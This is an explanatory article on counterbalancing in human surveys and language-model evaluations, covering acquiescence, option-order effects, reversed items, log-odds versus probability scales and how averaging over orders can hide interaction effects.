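# Counterbalancing in AI evaluations and when averaging hides interaction effects

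## Reversed items and swapped orders in human surveys

Counterbalancing means arranging a test or questionnaire so that its form, such as the order of the answer options, does not favour one answer over another. The researcher presents each item in several arrangements, so that every option appears in every position, or with every label, equally often, and then averages the answers. Psychologists and pollsters have done this for decades. Evaluators of language models now do the same by swapping the order of two options, exchanging the letters A and B, or reversing the wording of a statement.

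Counterbalancing is meant to remove response bias, a tendency to answer according to a question's form rather than its content. Averaging fully removes a bias only if the bias adds the same amount regardless of the question's content and the rest of the prompt. Statisticians call effects additive when their joint result is the sum of their separate results. When the size of one effect depends on another factor, or on the item, they call this an interaction, and an average can hide it. Survey researchers encountered this problem long before anyone gave questionnaires to AI systems.

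### Agreement and order effects in people

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures should match if content alone decided the answer. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about ten percentage points. The tendency appears even without any content, since people who must guess which answer an experimenter has in mind, without hearing a question, guess "agree" far more often than "disagree".

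A bias of this size can change what a survey seems to show. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* argues that this happens with conspiracy beliefs, which researchers often measure by asking people to endorse a claim. The bias can also distort comparisons between groups. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) gave some members of national samples agree-disagree statements and others a forced choice between two views. On these items, the link between education and opinion changed with the form of the question, so a researcher could reach different conclusions about education from essentially the same question.

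The order of the options also affects people's answers. Those who read a list tend to favour options near the top (a primacy effect), and those who hear it tend to favour options near the end (a recency effect). Krosnick attributes both effects, and much of acquiescence, to satisficing. A respondent who is tired, unmotivated or struggling with a hard question settles for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. On a printed card, that answer is usually near the top. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, respondents think most about the last options, because the interviewer pauses after them.

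*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports the classic experiment on printed lists. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have and picked the three most desirable. Two-thirds saw the list in its standard order and the rest saw it reversed. The share who picked honesty was 65.7% when it was third, in the standard order, and 48.4% when it was eleventh, in the reversed order.

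The table gives the six qualities that moved furthest. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is the odds of a quality being picked in the early place divided by its odds in the late place. The odds are the share of people who picked the quality divided by the share who did not.

| Quality | Early and late place | Picked when early | Picked when late | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
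|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 and 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| Is a good student | 1 and 13 | 16.4% | 6.5% | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 and 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 2 and 12 | 24.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Is honest | 3 and 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Is considerate of others | 3 and 11 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 14.6 | 2.0 |

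Moving from last place to first added 16 percentage points to good manners and 10 to good study, so the effect of position depends on content when measured in percentage points. The odds for both qualities, however, rose by nearly the same factor. Multiplying odds is the same as adding on a logarithmic scale, so the effects are roughly additive in log odds but not in percentage points. Anyone who claims that a bias is additive therefore has to specify the scale.

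The survey did not assign the cards purely at random, so respondents who saw the standard order were better educated than the others. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was. For several qualities, order affected the answers of people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies more than those of other respondents. Because the experiment used only two lists, nobody can tell whether second place is a weak position or whether people are hard to sway on success and curiosity.

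### Rotation, reversed items and the additive model

Reversing a list evens out each option's average position, but it does not put every option in every position (the seventh of 13 stays where it was). Rotation does this. With four options, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each option in each position once. Rotation still keeps neighbours together, since B directly follows A in three of those four orders. A balanced Latin square avoids this and also takes only four orders. In ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each option holds each position once and directly follows every other option once. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes the usual practice. The Center randomises many lists of options, and for scales with a natural order, such as "excellent" to "poor", it may reverse the scale for some respondents. According to the guide, this spreads the bias around but does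 not eliminate it. Krosnick and Alwin likewise point out that if every respondent gets a random order, the order effect turns into random error in the totals, but each person's own answer is as distorted as before.

A reversed item is the counterpart, for acquiescence, of a swapped order. It is a statement worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait that the other items measure. *True or False?* (Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues, 2019) gives the pair "Once I've started working on a task, nothing can distract me" and "I get distracted very easily" from a conscientiousness scale. Rensis Likert, after whom the common agree-disagree format is named, proposed in 1932 that half of the statements should be worded in each direction.

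A simple model of a single rating explains why this should work:

response = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is the middle of the response scale, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait is the rating that the respondent's real view would earn on an ordinary, forward item. Keying is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. Bias is the push toward agreement, and noise is random error that averages to zero. Over many answers the noise drops out, which leaves two means:

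forward mean = trait + bias

reversed mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias and leaves twice the distance between trait and midpoint. Adding them removes the trait and leaves twice the midpoint plus twice the bias. Hence:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − midpoint

Half the difference between a respondent's forward and reversed averages gives the trait, measured from the scale's midpoint. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. Suppose the midpoint is 3 and a respondent averages 4 on both the forward and the reversed items. Half the difference is 0, so the trait is 3. Half the sum is 4, so the bias is +1. A researcher who had used only forward items would have reported a trait of 4. Most researchers get the same trait score by recoding the reversed answers, so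 that 4 becomes 2, and averaging them with the forward answers, which gives 3 here.

This calculation estimates two unknowns from two means, so the model fits every possible pair of means exactly, and no pair can show that it is wrong. If the push toward agreement is 1 on forward items and 0 on reversed ones, the formula still returns a trait and a bias, but the trait estimate is off by half a point, half the difference between the two pushes. To detect this error, the researcher needs something beyond the two means, such as answers to other items, a different arrangement or an outside measure of the trait.

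### The dispute over reversed items

Primi and colleagues looked for such an outside measure in standardised test scores. They gave 12,987 pupils in the Brazilian state of São Paulo a questionnaire on five social and emotional skills, with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, and compared the answers with the pupils' test scores. For each pupil, they averaged the raw answers to 54 pairs of opposite statements, which is the half-sum of the additive model, and subtracted that index from every answer. The index averaged 2.92, so the pupils as a group did not lean toward agreement, but it varied between pupils with a standard deviation of 0.35. The correction raised the average correlation between the forward and reversed scales for the same skill from .26 to .70.

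In the raw answers, scales made of reversed items correlated more strongly with language test scores than scales made of forward items did, averaging .21 against .08. After the correction, both averaged .17. Primi and colleagues attribute the original gap to acquiescence. Pupils who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse on tests. Their agreeing raises their scores on forward items, which weakens the correlation with achievement, and lowers their scores on reversed items, which strengthens it.

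Some of this convergence follows from the arithmetic of the correction. The index is the average of a pupil's forward and reversed means, so subtracting it makes the forward score and the recoded reversed score over the whole questionnaire identical, whatever made them differ before. Their average correlations with any outside measure must then be close. The raw gap of .21 against .08 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the correction. But pupils who read poorly and misunderstand reversed items would produce a gap in the same direction, and the gap was slightly wider for language than for mathematics (.13 against .09).

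A long-standing objection to reversed items is that respondents misread them. IEA's *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) notes that some respondents lack the reading skill to handle mixed wordings, while others read the first item carefully and answer the rest as if they were worded the same way. Under the additive model, both kinds of misreading distort the estimates of trait and agreement bias. For example, respondents with a trait of 4 and no agreement bias answer 2 if they read a reversed item correctly and 4 if they miss the reversal. If a quarter miss it, the reversed mean is 2.5, and the formulas give a trait of 3.75 and a bias of +0.25. For respondents with a trait of 2, the same rate of misreading gives a bias of −0.25. The estimated bias therefore changes sign with the trait, which would not happen if it came from a general tendency to agree.

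Even attentive respondents can answer reversed items wrongly. In *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008) varied the wording of items and timed the answers. They found a pattern of errors that fitted the number of mental steps needed to compare a statement with a belief, and that neither inattention nor acquiescence could explain. For example, a person who dislikes parties and reads "I do not like parties" must remember the negation, check it against the belief and then agree with a denial. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish errors caused by reversal, by negation and by the use of an opposite word, because an item can have any of these features without the others.

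*Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, 2013) adds a source of bias that a balanced scale can miss entirely. A question about being talkative brings talkative moments to mind, and a question about being quiet brings quiet ones. When related items are grouped together, respondents use the memories prompted by the first item to answer the rest, so their answers are consistent but tilted toward the first item. Because the forward and reversed answers don't contradict each other, their half-sum shows no bias, and the tilt becomes part of the trait score. Weijters and colleagues therefore vary which kind of item comes first and whether related items are grouped or separated, and they measure acquiescence separately, on unrelated statements. On their account, the arrangement should not affect true acquiescence, while careless reading should be worst when a reversed item follows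 a block of forward ones.

A deeper objection is that the respondent may be making no mistake. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a review, discusses an example from Kam and colleagues. A person of average height can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short", and agree with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short". If disagreement is scored 2 and agreement 4, the additive model applied to "I am tall" and "I am short" gives a trait of 3, which is right, and a bias of −1, which does not exist. "I am tall" paired with "I am not tall" gives a trait of 2 and no bias, and "I am not short" paired with "I am short" gives a trait of 4. The same person is therefore measured as average, short or tall depending on how the researcher reversed the item.

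Overall, the review argues that researchers assume a reversed item means the exact opposite of the forward one, and then blame the respondent whenever the two answers aren't opposite. It acknowledges that its own linguistic explanations have not been tested directly. But the height example shows, without any experiment, that a person can logically disagree with both a statement and its reversal, so the 10% in Krosnick's figures who did so were not necessarily all contrary or careless.

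There is also good evidence that a person's acquiescence varies. Krosnick reports that a person's tendency to agree on one set of agree-disagree items correlates at only .34, on average, with the same tendency on another set in the same sitting. The tendency rises when questions are hard and when people are tired. In a 1946 passage that Primi and colleagues quote, Lee Cronbach argued that such tendencies affect an answer only when the respondent is to some degree uncertain about the item. If Cronbach was right, the bias is large on some items and absent on others, so subtracting the same index from all of a person's answers corrects some too little and others too much. Weijters and colleagues describe statistical models that assume the bias affects every item equally, as the additive formula does, and others that estimate it separately for each item.

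Critics of reversed items still support using them, for good reasons. The 2025 review recommends keeping them, as do Weijters and Baumgartner, with caution, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*. Reversed items cover the low end of a trait, which forward items reach poorly, and dropping them leaves any agreement bias in the score undetected. But it is doubtful that reversed items cancel this bias. A half-sum far from the midpoint suggests that something other than the trait affected the answers, and further work is needed to tell whether the cause was agreement, misreading or a pair of statements that were never opposites.

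### How a language model gives an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To ask a survey question, the evaluator puts the question and its options into a prompt and looks at what the model outputs where the answer should go.

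An evaluator can give the same model both orders or both wordings of a question without either answer affecting the other, if each version is asked in a fresh context with nothing from earlier exchanges. Krosnick and Alwin could not do this with people and had to compare two groups. In a running conversation, earlier questions and answers stay in the model's context and can influence later answers, as they can in an interview.

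The most direct way to read the answer is from the token probabilities. If the options are A and B, the evaluator takes the probabilities of the two letters at the answer's position and rescales them to sum to one. For a rating, the evaluator can weight each number by its probability, so 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "5" gives 4.4. But if the letters together held only 5% of the probability, the rescaled figures describe a rare case, because the model would nearly always have written something else, perhaps a refusal. Many commercial services disclose only the largest of these probabilities, or none.

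The alternative is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, with no other limits on the choice of tokens, the answers follow the model's own probabilities, so the count estimates those probabilities. The error shrinks as the number of draws grows. With 100 draws and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeating the question adds almost no information. The answer also stays the same if changing the order lowers that option's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, which hides an order effect of 30 percentage points.

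Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final letter then depends on the particular reasoning before it, and is often close to 0 or 1 once that reasoning has reached a conclusion. To learn how often such a model gives each answer, the evaluator has to sample the whole response several times, including the reasoning.

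## What an average over orders recovers and what it loses

The simplest counterbalanced evaluation gives a model two options, X and Y, and asks for a choice in both orders. Suppose the model picks X with probability 0.80 when X comes first and 0.60 when X comes second. If position adds a fixed amount to whichever option comes first and takes the same amount from the other, then:

probability of X when first = preference + position effect

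probability of X when second = preference − position effect

The average of the two probabilities gives a preference of 0.70, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.10. Moving X from second place to first raises its probability by twice the position effect, or 20 percentage points. Some papers report half the difference and others the full difference, so it helps to check which one a published figure is.

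*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same reasoning works for any number of options, K. The proof rotates the list through K orders and assumes that each position adds its own fixed offset to the probability of the option there. In each order, the probabilities sum to one with or without the offsets, so the offsets must sum to zero. Each option receives every offset once across the K rotations, so the offsets cancel in the average. Five options take five calls to the model instead of the 120 needed to cover every order.

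The proof is sound, but its assumption cannot hold everywhere, because an option with a probability of 0.95 can't gain another 0.10. This matters for the models that Samanta and colleagues tested, because the larger ones often pushed their predictions toward 0 or 1 in a coin-flipping task.

### Why one swap cannot test additivity

The average equals the preference only if the bias toward the first position is equally strong whichever option is there. Swapping the order once cannot show whether it is, because two unknowns, the preference and the bias, can always be chosen to fit the two observed probabilities exactly, and other assumptions fit them just as well. The same was true of the two means for forward and reversed items.

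The table applies four assumptions to two pairs of answers. One assumption uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

| Assumption about position | Preference if X gets 0.80 first, 0.60 second | Preference if X gets 0.96 first, 0.20 second |
|---|---|---|
| The pull is three times as strong on X as on Y | 0.65 | 0.39 |
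| The pull is equal for both, in probability | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| The pull is equal for both, in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The model sometimes ignores the content and takes the first option | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Every entry reproduces its pair of answers exactly. In the last row, for example, the model ignores the content and picks the first option in 20% of its answers, and otherwise picks X with probability 0.75. It therefore picks X with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80 when X is first and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 when X is second. The choice of assumption makes little difference when the two orders nearly agree, but when they disagree as much as 0.96 and 0.20 do, we cannot tell from the data which option the model prefers.

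More items help an evaluator test whether the position effect is additive. With 100 items and a single shared position effect, there are 200 probabilities and 101 unknowns, which leaves 99 degrees of freedom to test the additive model. If the gap between orders is 20 percentage points on one item and 7 on another, and sampling error cannot explain the difference, the effect is not additive in probability.

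But a constant gap doesn't prove that the average is right. The model that ignores the content in 20% of its answers shows a gap of 20 points on every item, but its average is always closer to 0.5 than its preference is. Varying another factor can reveal this error. If a new layout strengthens the position effect and also changes the average, then either the average contains some of the position effect or the layout has changed the preference.

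With three or more options, an evaluator who can read all the probabilities can test the additive model within a single item. A full rotation of K options yields K(K − 1) independent numbers, and the model has 2(K − 1) unknowns. The difference is the number of independent checks on the model, which is zero for two options, two for three options and six for four. If the model fails the test, the cause may be neighbouring options rather than position, because rotation keeps most neighbours together.

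### Opposite effects on different items

Suppose moving X from second place to first raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.7 on half of the items and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 on the other half. The average effect and the change in any total are both zero, so an evaluator who looks only at totals will conclude that order does not matter, even though it changes the more likely answer on every item. Renaming the options cannot produce this pattern, because on any given item, moving either option from second place to first changes that option's probability in the same direction.

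*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models' answers to questions from the American law school admission test before and after shuffling the options. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers, but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so their accuracy hardly changed. The study concludes that these models were answering partly at random. That may be so, but order effects that help on some questions and hurt on others would produce the same result. Running the original order twice would show how many answers change without any shuffling.

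Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, removed randomness from the comparison by reading the probabilities of the four answer letters directly. They gave two small models 1,200 multiple-choice questions each, in eight orders. With the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen option changed at least once on 77% of the questions. Yet its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, and moving 15% of them to other letters would have made the shares equal. For the larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 55% and 7%. An even spread of letters is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't affect individual answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) recommends reporting the two quantities separately.

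Averaging over other features of the prompt can hide effects in the same way. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b model two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favored the document it read first. When the headings were neutral, removing a phrase that both documents repeated strengthened this preference by 0.400 in log-odds. When the headings marked one source as official, removing the phrase weakened the preference by 0.110, although the 95% interval includes zero. On average, the preference strengthened by 0.145, and that interval also includes zero. The difference between the two effects, 0.509, is clearly not zero, so Fitch uses the average only for description. The study used only 13 word pairs, and Fitch added the test of the difference after the main run.

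Averaging over models can also hide interaction effects. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested every combination of several prompt features and found that some effects had opposite signs in different models.

### The scale on which effects add

Position may also have a regular effect that is additive in log-odds rather than in probability, as it roughly was for good manners and good study on the printed survey card. Language models compute probabilities from scores, and the difference between two options' scores equals their log-odds. A bias that adds a constant to one option's score therefore shifts the log-odds by a constant, which is a further reason to expect this kind of effect in language models.

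The table shows how swapping the order and averaging affect such a model's results. The preference is the log-odds of X without bias. The bias is added when X comes first and subtracted when it comes second.

| Preference | Bias | X first | X second | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.558 | 0.881 |
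| 0.5 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

The preference for X is the same in the top three rows, but the average falls from 0.842 to 0.558 as the bias grows. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so when X is already likely, putting it first raises its probability less than putting it second lowers it, and the two changes no longer cancel. The last row is an unbiased model with a much weaker preference for X. Its average of 0.622 is higher than the strongly biased model's 0.558, so an evaluator who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that the unbiased model prefers X more strongly.

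As long as the bias is equal and opposite in log-odds under the two orders, the average stays on the same side of 0.5 as the model's preference. It can therefore show which option the model favours even when it badly understates how strongly. As the bias grows, the average approaches 0.5, which is also the value for a model with no preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines this confusion in models that give the same letter under both orders.

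The flattening also creates apparent interactions between position and content. A bias of 1 in log-odds produces a gap between the two orders of 46 percentage points when the preference is 0, 22 points when it is 2 and 1.5 points when it is 5. In percentages, the bias seems to affect uncertain answers much more than confident ones, although it is the same size in log-odds throughout. A response is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a bias can hardly move it.

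Saturation makes a small order effect hard to interpret. In the law school test study, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with the original order and 97.4% with the shuffled one, a difference of one question out of 77. The model could have no position bias, or it could have a moderate bias but give answers that are too certain for the bias to change them. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tries to separate the two cases by fitting the logistic curve behind the table above to answers on dilemmas where a model is more and less decided.

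Khan and colleagues grouped questions by the margin between a model's two most likely options. Qwen3-0.6B's choice differed in 72% of the pairs of orders they compared on questions with the narrowest margins, and in none on questions with the widest. They note that this is partly built in, since a small push is enough to change a close answer. They then reduced the model's weights to 4-bit precision, which lowered its accuracy and made it heavily favour one position. After this change, its choice differed in 51% of pairs even on the questions that previously had the widest margins. They think the stronger pull toward one position is the likely reason, but they did not test it.

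### Averaging log-odds instead

If the bias is additive in log-odds, averaging the log-odds rather than the probabilities recovers the preference. With a preference of 2 and a bias of 4, the log-odds of X are 6 when X comes first and −2 when it comes second. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881.

Averaging log-odds works well when the evaluator can read precise probabilities, but it can fail badly when the evaluator has to count answers. Suppose the evaluator takes 20 draws in each order from the model just described. The model picks X with probability 0.998 when X is in first place, so X will usually win all 20 draws, which makes the observed log-odds infinite. A common fix adds half a count to each option, which turns 20 out of 20 into log-odds of 3.71. If X wins 2 of the 20 draws in second place, the same fix gives −2.00. The average is 0.86, or a probability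 of 0.70, well below 0.881. With 100 draws per order, if X wins all 100 in first place and 12 in second, the resulting probability is 0.84. The estimate depends heavily on the number of draws and on the fix, because the counts give almost no information about how far the probability is above about 0.95.

A temperature of 0 makes the problem worse because every share is then 0 or 1. Reading the final letter's probability after a single chain of reasoning also makes it worse, because the log-odds are then extreme and averaging them gives enormous weight to whatever that chain concluded. Using log-odds is also an assumption, and averaging them doesn't recover the preference either if the model sometimes ignores the content and takes the first option.

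The choice of scale may matter little in practice for picking the best answer, because an average that distorts the size of a preference can still point to the right option. Khan and colleagues combined four rotations of each question by averaging probabilities, by averaging their logarithms and by majority vote. With weights stored at 4 bits, the differences in accuracy they report were at most half a percentage point for either model, too small to distinguish from zero. The methods differed more in stability, which Khan and colleagues measured by comparing the answer from four rotations of the original list with the answer from four rotations of the reversed list. For the smaller model, the two answers disagreed on 27% of questions with averaged logarithms, 31% with averaged probabilities and 33% with the vote. The scale matters much more when comparing the strength of preferences between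 models or topics.

### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Some interactions appear on one scale and vanish on another, so it helps to know which ones can vanish. Psychologists faced this question in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Recall is a probability, and nobody knows how it depends on the information left in memory, so the faster fall doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating recall to the information left in memory. Forgetting was faster in that condition on two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions on another, and slower in that condition on the last.

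*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. Over 100 kilometres, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Under Loftus's rule, a change of scale that keeps larger values larger can remove an interaction, provided the results don't cross over and no probability is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose X gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second on one item, and 0.95 and 0.88 on another. The gaps are 20 and 7 points, but the results don't cross over, because X does better in first place on both items and better on the second item in both orders. Some scale therefore makes the gaps equal. Log-odds very nearly do, with gaps of 0.98 and 0.95.

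If first place raises X from 0.3 to 0.7 on one item and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 on another, the direction of the effect depends on the item, and no rescaling can change that. A crossing can also occur when first place helps X on both items. If X gets 0.80 in first place and 0.60 in second on one item, and 0.75 and 0.65 on the other, the first item has the higher value when X comes first and the lower value when X comes second. Two models can cross in the same way. In the earlier table, the model with a preference of 2 and a bias of 4 is above the unbiased model in one order (0.998 to 0.622) and below it in the other (0.119 to 0.622). No common scale gives these two models the same position effect, although averaging log-odds within each model still recovers its preference.

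With three or more levels of each factor, an interaction can be impossible to remove even though nothing crosses. Loftus gives this hypothetical example, in which the rows might be three wordings and the columns three positions:

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Row q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Row p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from bottom to top. Suppose some scale turned each cell into a row value plus a column value. Since 0.70 is more than 0.65, r + b must exceed q + c. Since 0.45 is more than 0.35, q + a must exceed p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q shows that r + a must exceed p + c. But the table has 0.50 for r + a and 0.55 for p + c, so no such scale exists. The condition that the third inequality must hold whenever the first two do is called double cancellation.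 It is useful for evaluations with several wordings and several orders, though sampling error can break it when cells are close.

A common case in evaluations falls between the clear ones, where a bias shows up on some items and seems absent from others. In principle, rescaling can't turn a true zero into an effect. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on a condition where performance is at ceiling or at chance, because small differences are very hard to detect there. The claim that a model shows position bias on hard questions and none on easy ones relies on such a condition.

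Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and non-removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors in the 2008 issues of *Psychology and Aging*, and classified only four as impossible to remove. When they showed a removable interaction to 100 psychology students and staff, four recognised that it was removable.

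A removable interaction still matters for estimating how often users will get a different answer, because a change of 22 percentage points affects more users than a change of 1.5 points, whatever scale the analysis uses. However, it is not reliable evidence that position acts differently on different content.

### Labels that move with positions

An ordinary swap also confounds the effects of position and label, and no choice of scale can fix this. Most prompts label the first option A and the second B, so when the evaluator swaps the texts, X changes both its position and its label. If the answer changes, the evaluator can't tell which of the two caused it.

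*PageRecall* (2026) tests how well a system answers questions from scientific papers. Over 50 questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It might have favoured the letter D or the last option, and testing a single order cannot distinguish the two explanations. Moving the option texts around under fixed letters evens out the bias but does not reveal its cause, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges about its own test. Both causes seem to be real. Earlier work cited in *GYROval* (2026) found that the letter mattered more than the position, while *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) changed the labels on legal questions and found that position mattered more.

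To separate them, the evaluator needs a crossed design, which runs every combination of the two factors, including lists in which the label B comes before the label A. The table shows the four combinations. A plus sign means that an effect raises the response for X in that cell, and a minus sign means that the effect lowers it.

| Cell | Place of X | Label of X | Preference | Position | Label | Position × label |
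|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | second | B | + | − | − | + |
| 3 | first | B | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | second | A | + | − | + | − |

An ordinary swap uses only cells 1 and 2. Position and label have matching signs in both rows, so half the difference between the cells gives position plus label. Preference and the interaction also have matching signs, so half the sum gives preference plus interaction.

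Suppose that, in log-odds, the preference is 1.0, the position effect 0.5, the label effect 0.3 and the interaction 0.2. The four cells are then 2.0, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The ordinary swap uses only the first two cells and gives a preference of 1.2 and a "position effect" of 0.8. With all four cells, the evaluator can recover each effect separately by multiplying each cell by the sign in the relevant column, adding the results and dividing by four. If the label effect had been −0.5, the position and label effects would have cancelled, and the ordinary swap would have shown no bias.

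The labels run A, B in cells 1 and 2, and B, A in cells 3 and 4. The interaction is half the difference between the preference for X under the usual A, B labelling and the preference for X under the reversed labelling. It would differ from zero if, for example, the reversed labelling weakened the model's preference.

In the Gemma study, Fitch applied the same algebra to other factors, varying which document came first and which word carried the more recent source's label. Swapping only the documents would have mixed the model's bias toward a word with the influence of the source. With all four combinations, the source moved the answer by 1.054 in log-odds and position moved it by 0.265 in the condition where the two competed most directly. The contrast that should have been zero was 0.011. This is reassuring but not independent evidence, because Fitch had excluded one word pair for failing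 the same check in the same condition.

Four cells give only four numbers for four unknowns, so the model again fits perfectly. Checking whether the four effects stay the same from one item to the next requires more items or factors.

### When the average is the right target

The plain average is still an unbiased estimate of the mean response over the arrangements that the evaluator used. This is true whatever the interactions and on whatever scale the effects add, for counts from a few draws as well as for exact probabilities. But it is a mistake to read that mean as the preference the model would show if position had no effect.

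The mean also has practical value. Averaging four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for Khan and colleagues' smaller model, and from 67.4% to 71.2% for their larger one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade texts by choosing from a list of possible scores. It compared showing the list in balanced orders with repeating one fixed order equally often. Balancing brought the grades detectably closer to human ones in 8 of 12 comparisons and never made them detectably worse. The gains came from the models with the strongest position bias.

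Social scientists have worked out what such an average means in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it, the researcher changes one attribute, holds all the others fixed, records the change in the probability that people choose the profile, and then averages this change over the joint distribution of the other attributes:

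average effect = sum over all combinations of the other attributes of (share of that combination × effect within it)

This definition allows the effect to differ between combinations, and *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) points out that it usually does. The average therefore depends on each combination's share, and it may fail to capture some interactions, as *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes. Researchers can give every combination equal weight or, as *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes, use the frequencies in their sample. They can also estimate the effect within a subgroup of profiles, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) discusses. For an evaluator of language models, this would mean reporting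 each order separately.

Equal weights are right when all the arrangements will occur equally often in use. For example, the model with a preference of 2 and a bias of 4 picks X with probability 0.998 when X is listed first and 0.119 when it is listed second. If a product shuffles the options for every user, 56% of users will get X, and this plain average is the number the developer needs. The bias-free figure of 0.881 doesn't apply to any user's situation. If the product puts X first 90% of the time, the right figure is 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.119, or 91%.

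Sometimes a single arrangement is the right target. In the four-cell example, the ordinary swap gave a preference of 1.2 and the full design gave 1.0, but 1.2 is more relevant if the model will only ever see lists labelled A, B. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication changes people's messages, similarly keeps survey options in their conventional order, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and treats any order effect as part of how people really communicate. Reversing the order changed its reported measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, although two totals can be this close even when individual answers move in opposite directions.

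The choice of weights matters most when the effect of position varies widely. Across the ten prompt templates in Fitch's study, the pull toward the first document ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 in log-odds, although the disagreement between the documents was the same throughout. An average over those templates applies to a product only if the product uses similar prompts in roughly the same proportions.

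## Reversed items in questionnaires given to models

Researchers often give language models personality inventories and attitude scales that psychologists wrote for people, and read the scores as a description of the model's character. Reversed items are the standard protection against a model that agrees with every statement. Before averaging, the evaluator recodes the answers to the reversed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, this means subtracting each of those answers from 6.

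Recoding reversed items is easy to forget. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a 68-item workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. Thirteen items were reversed, and in an earlier audit they had compared the models' unrecoded answers to those items with recoded human answers. Correcting the scoring changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion that models could not replace human respondents.

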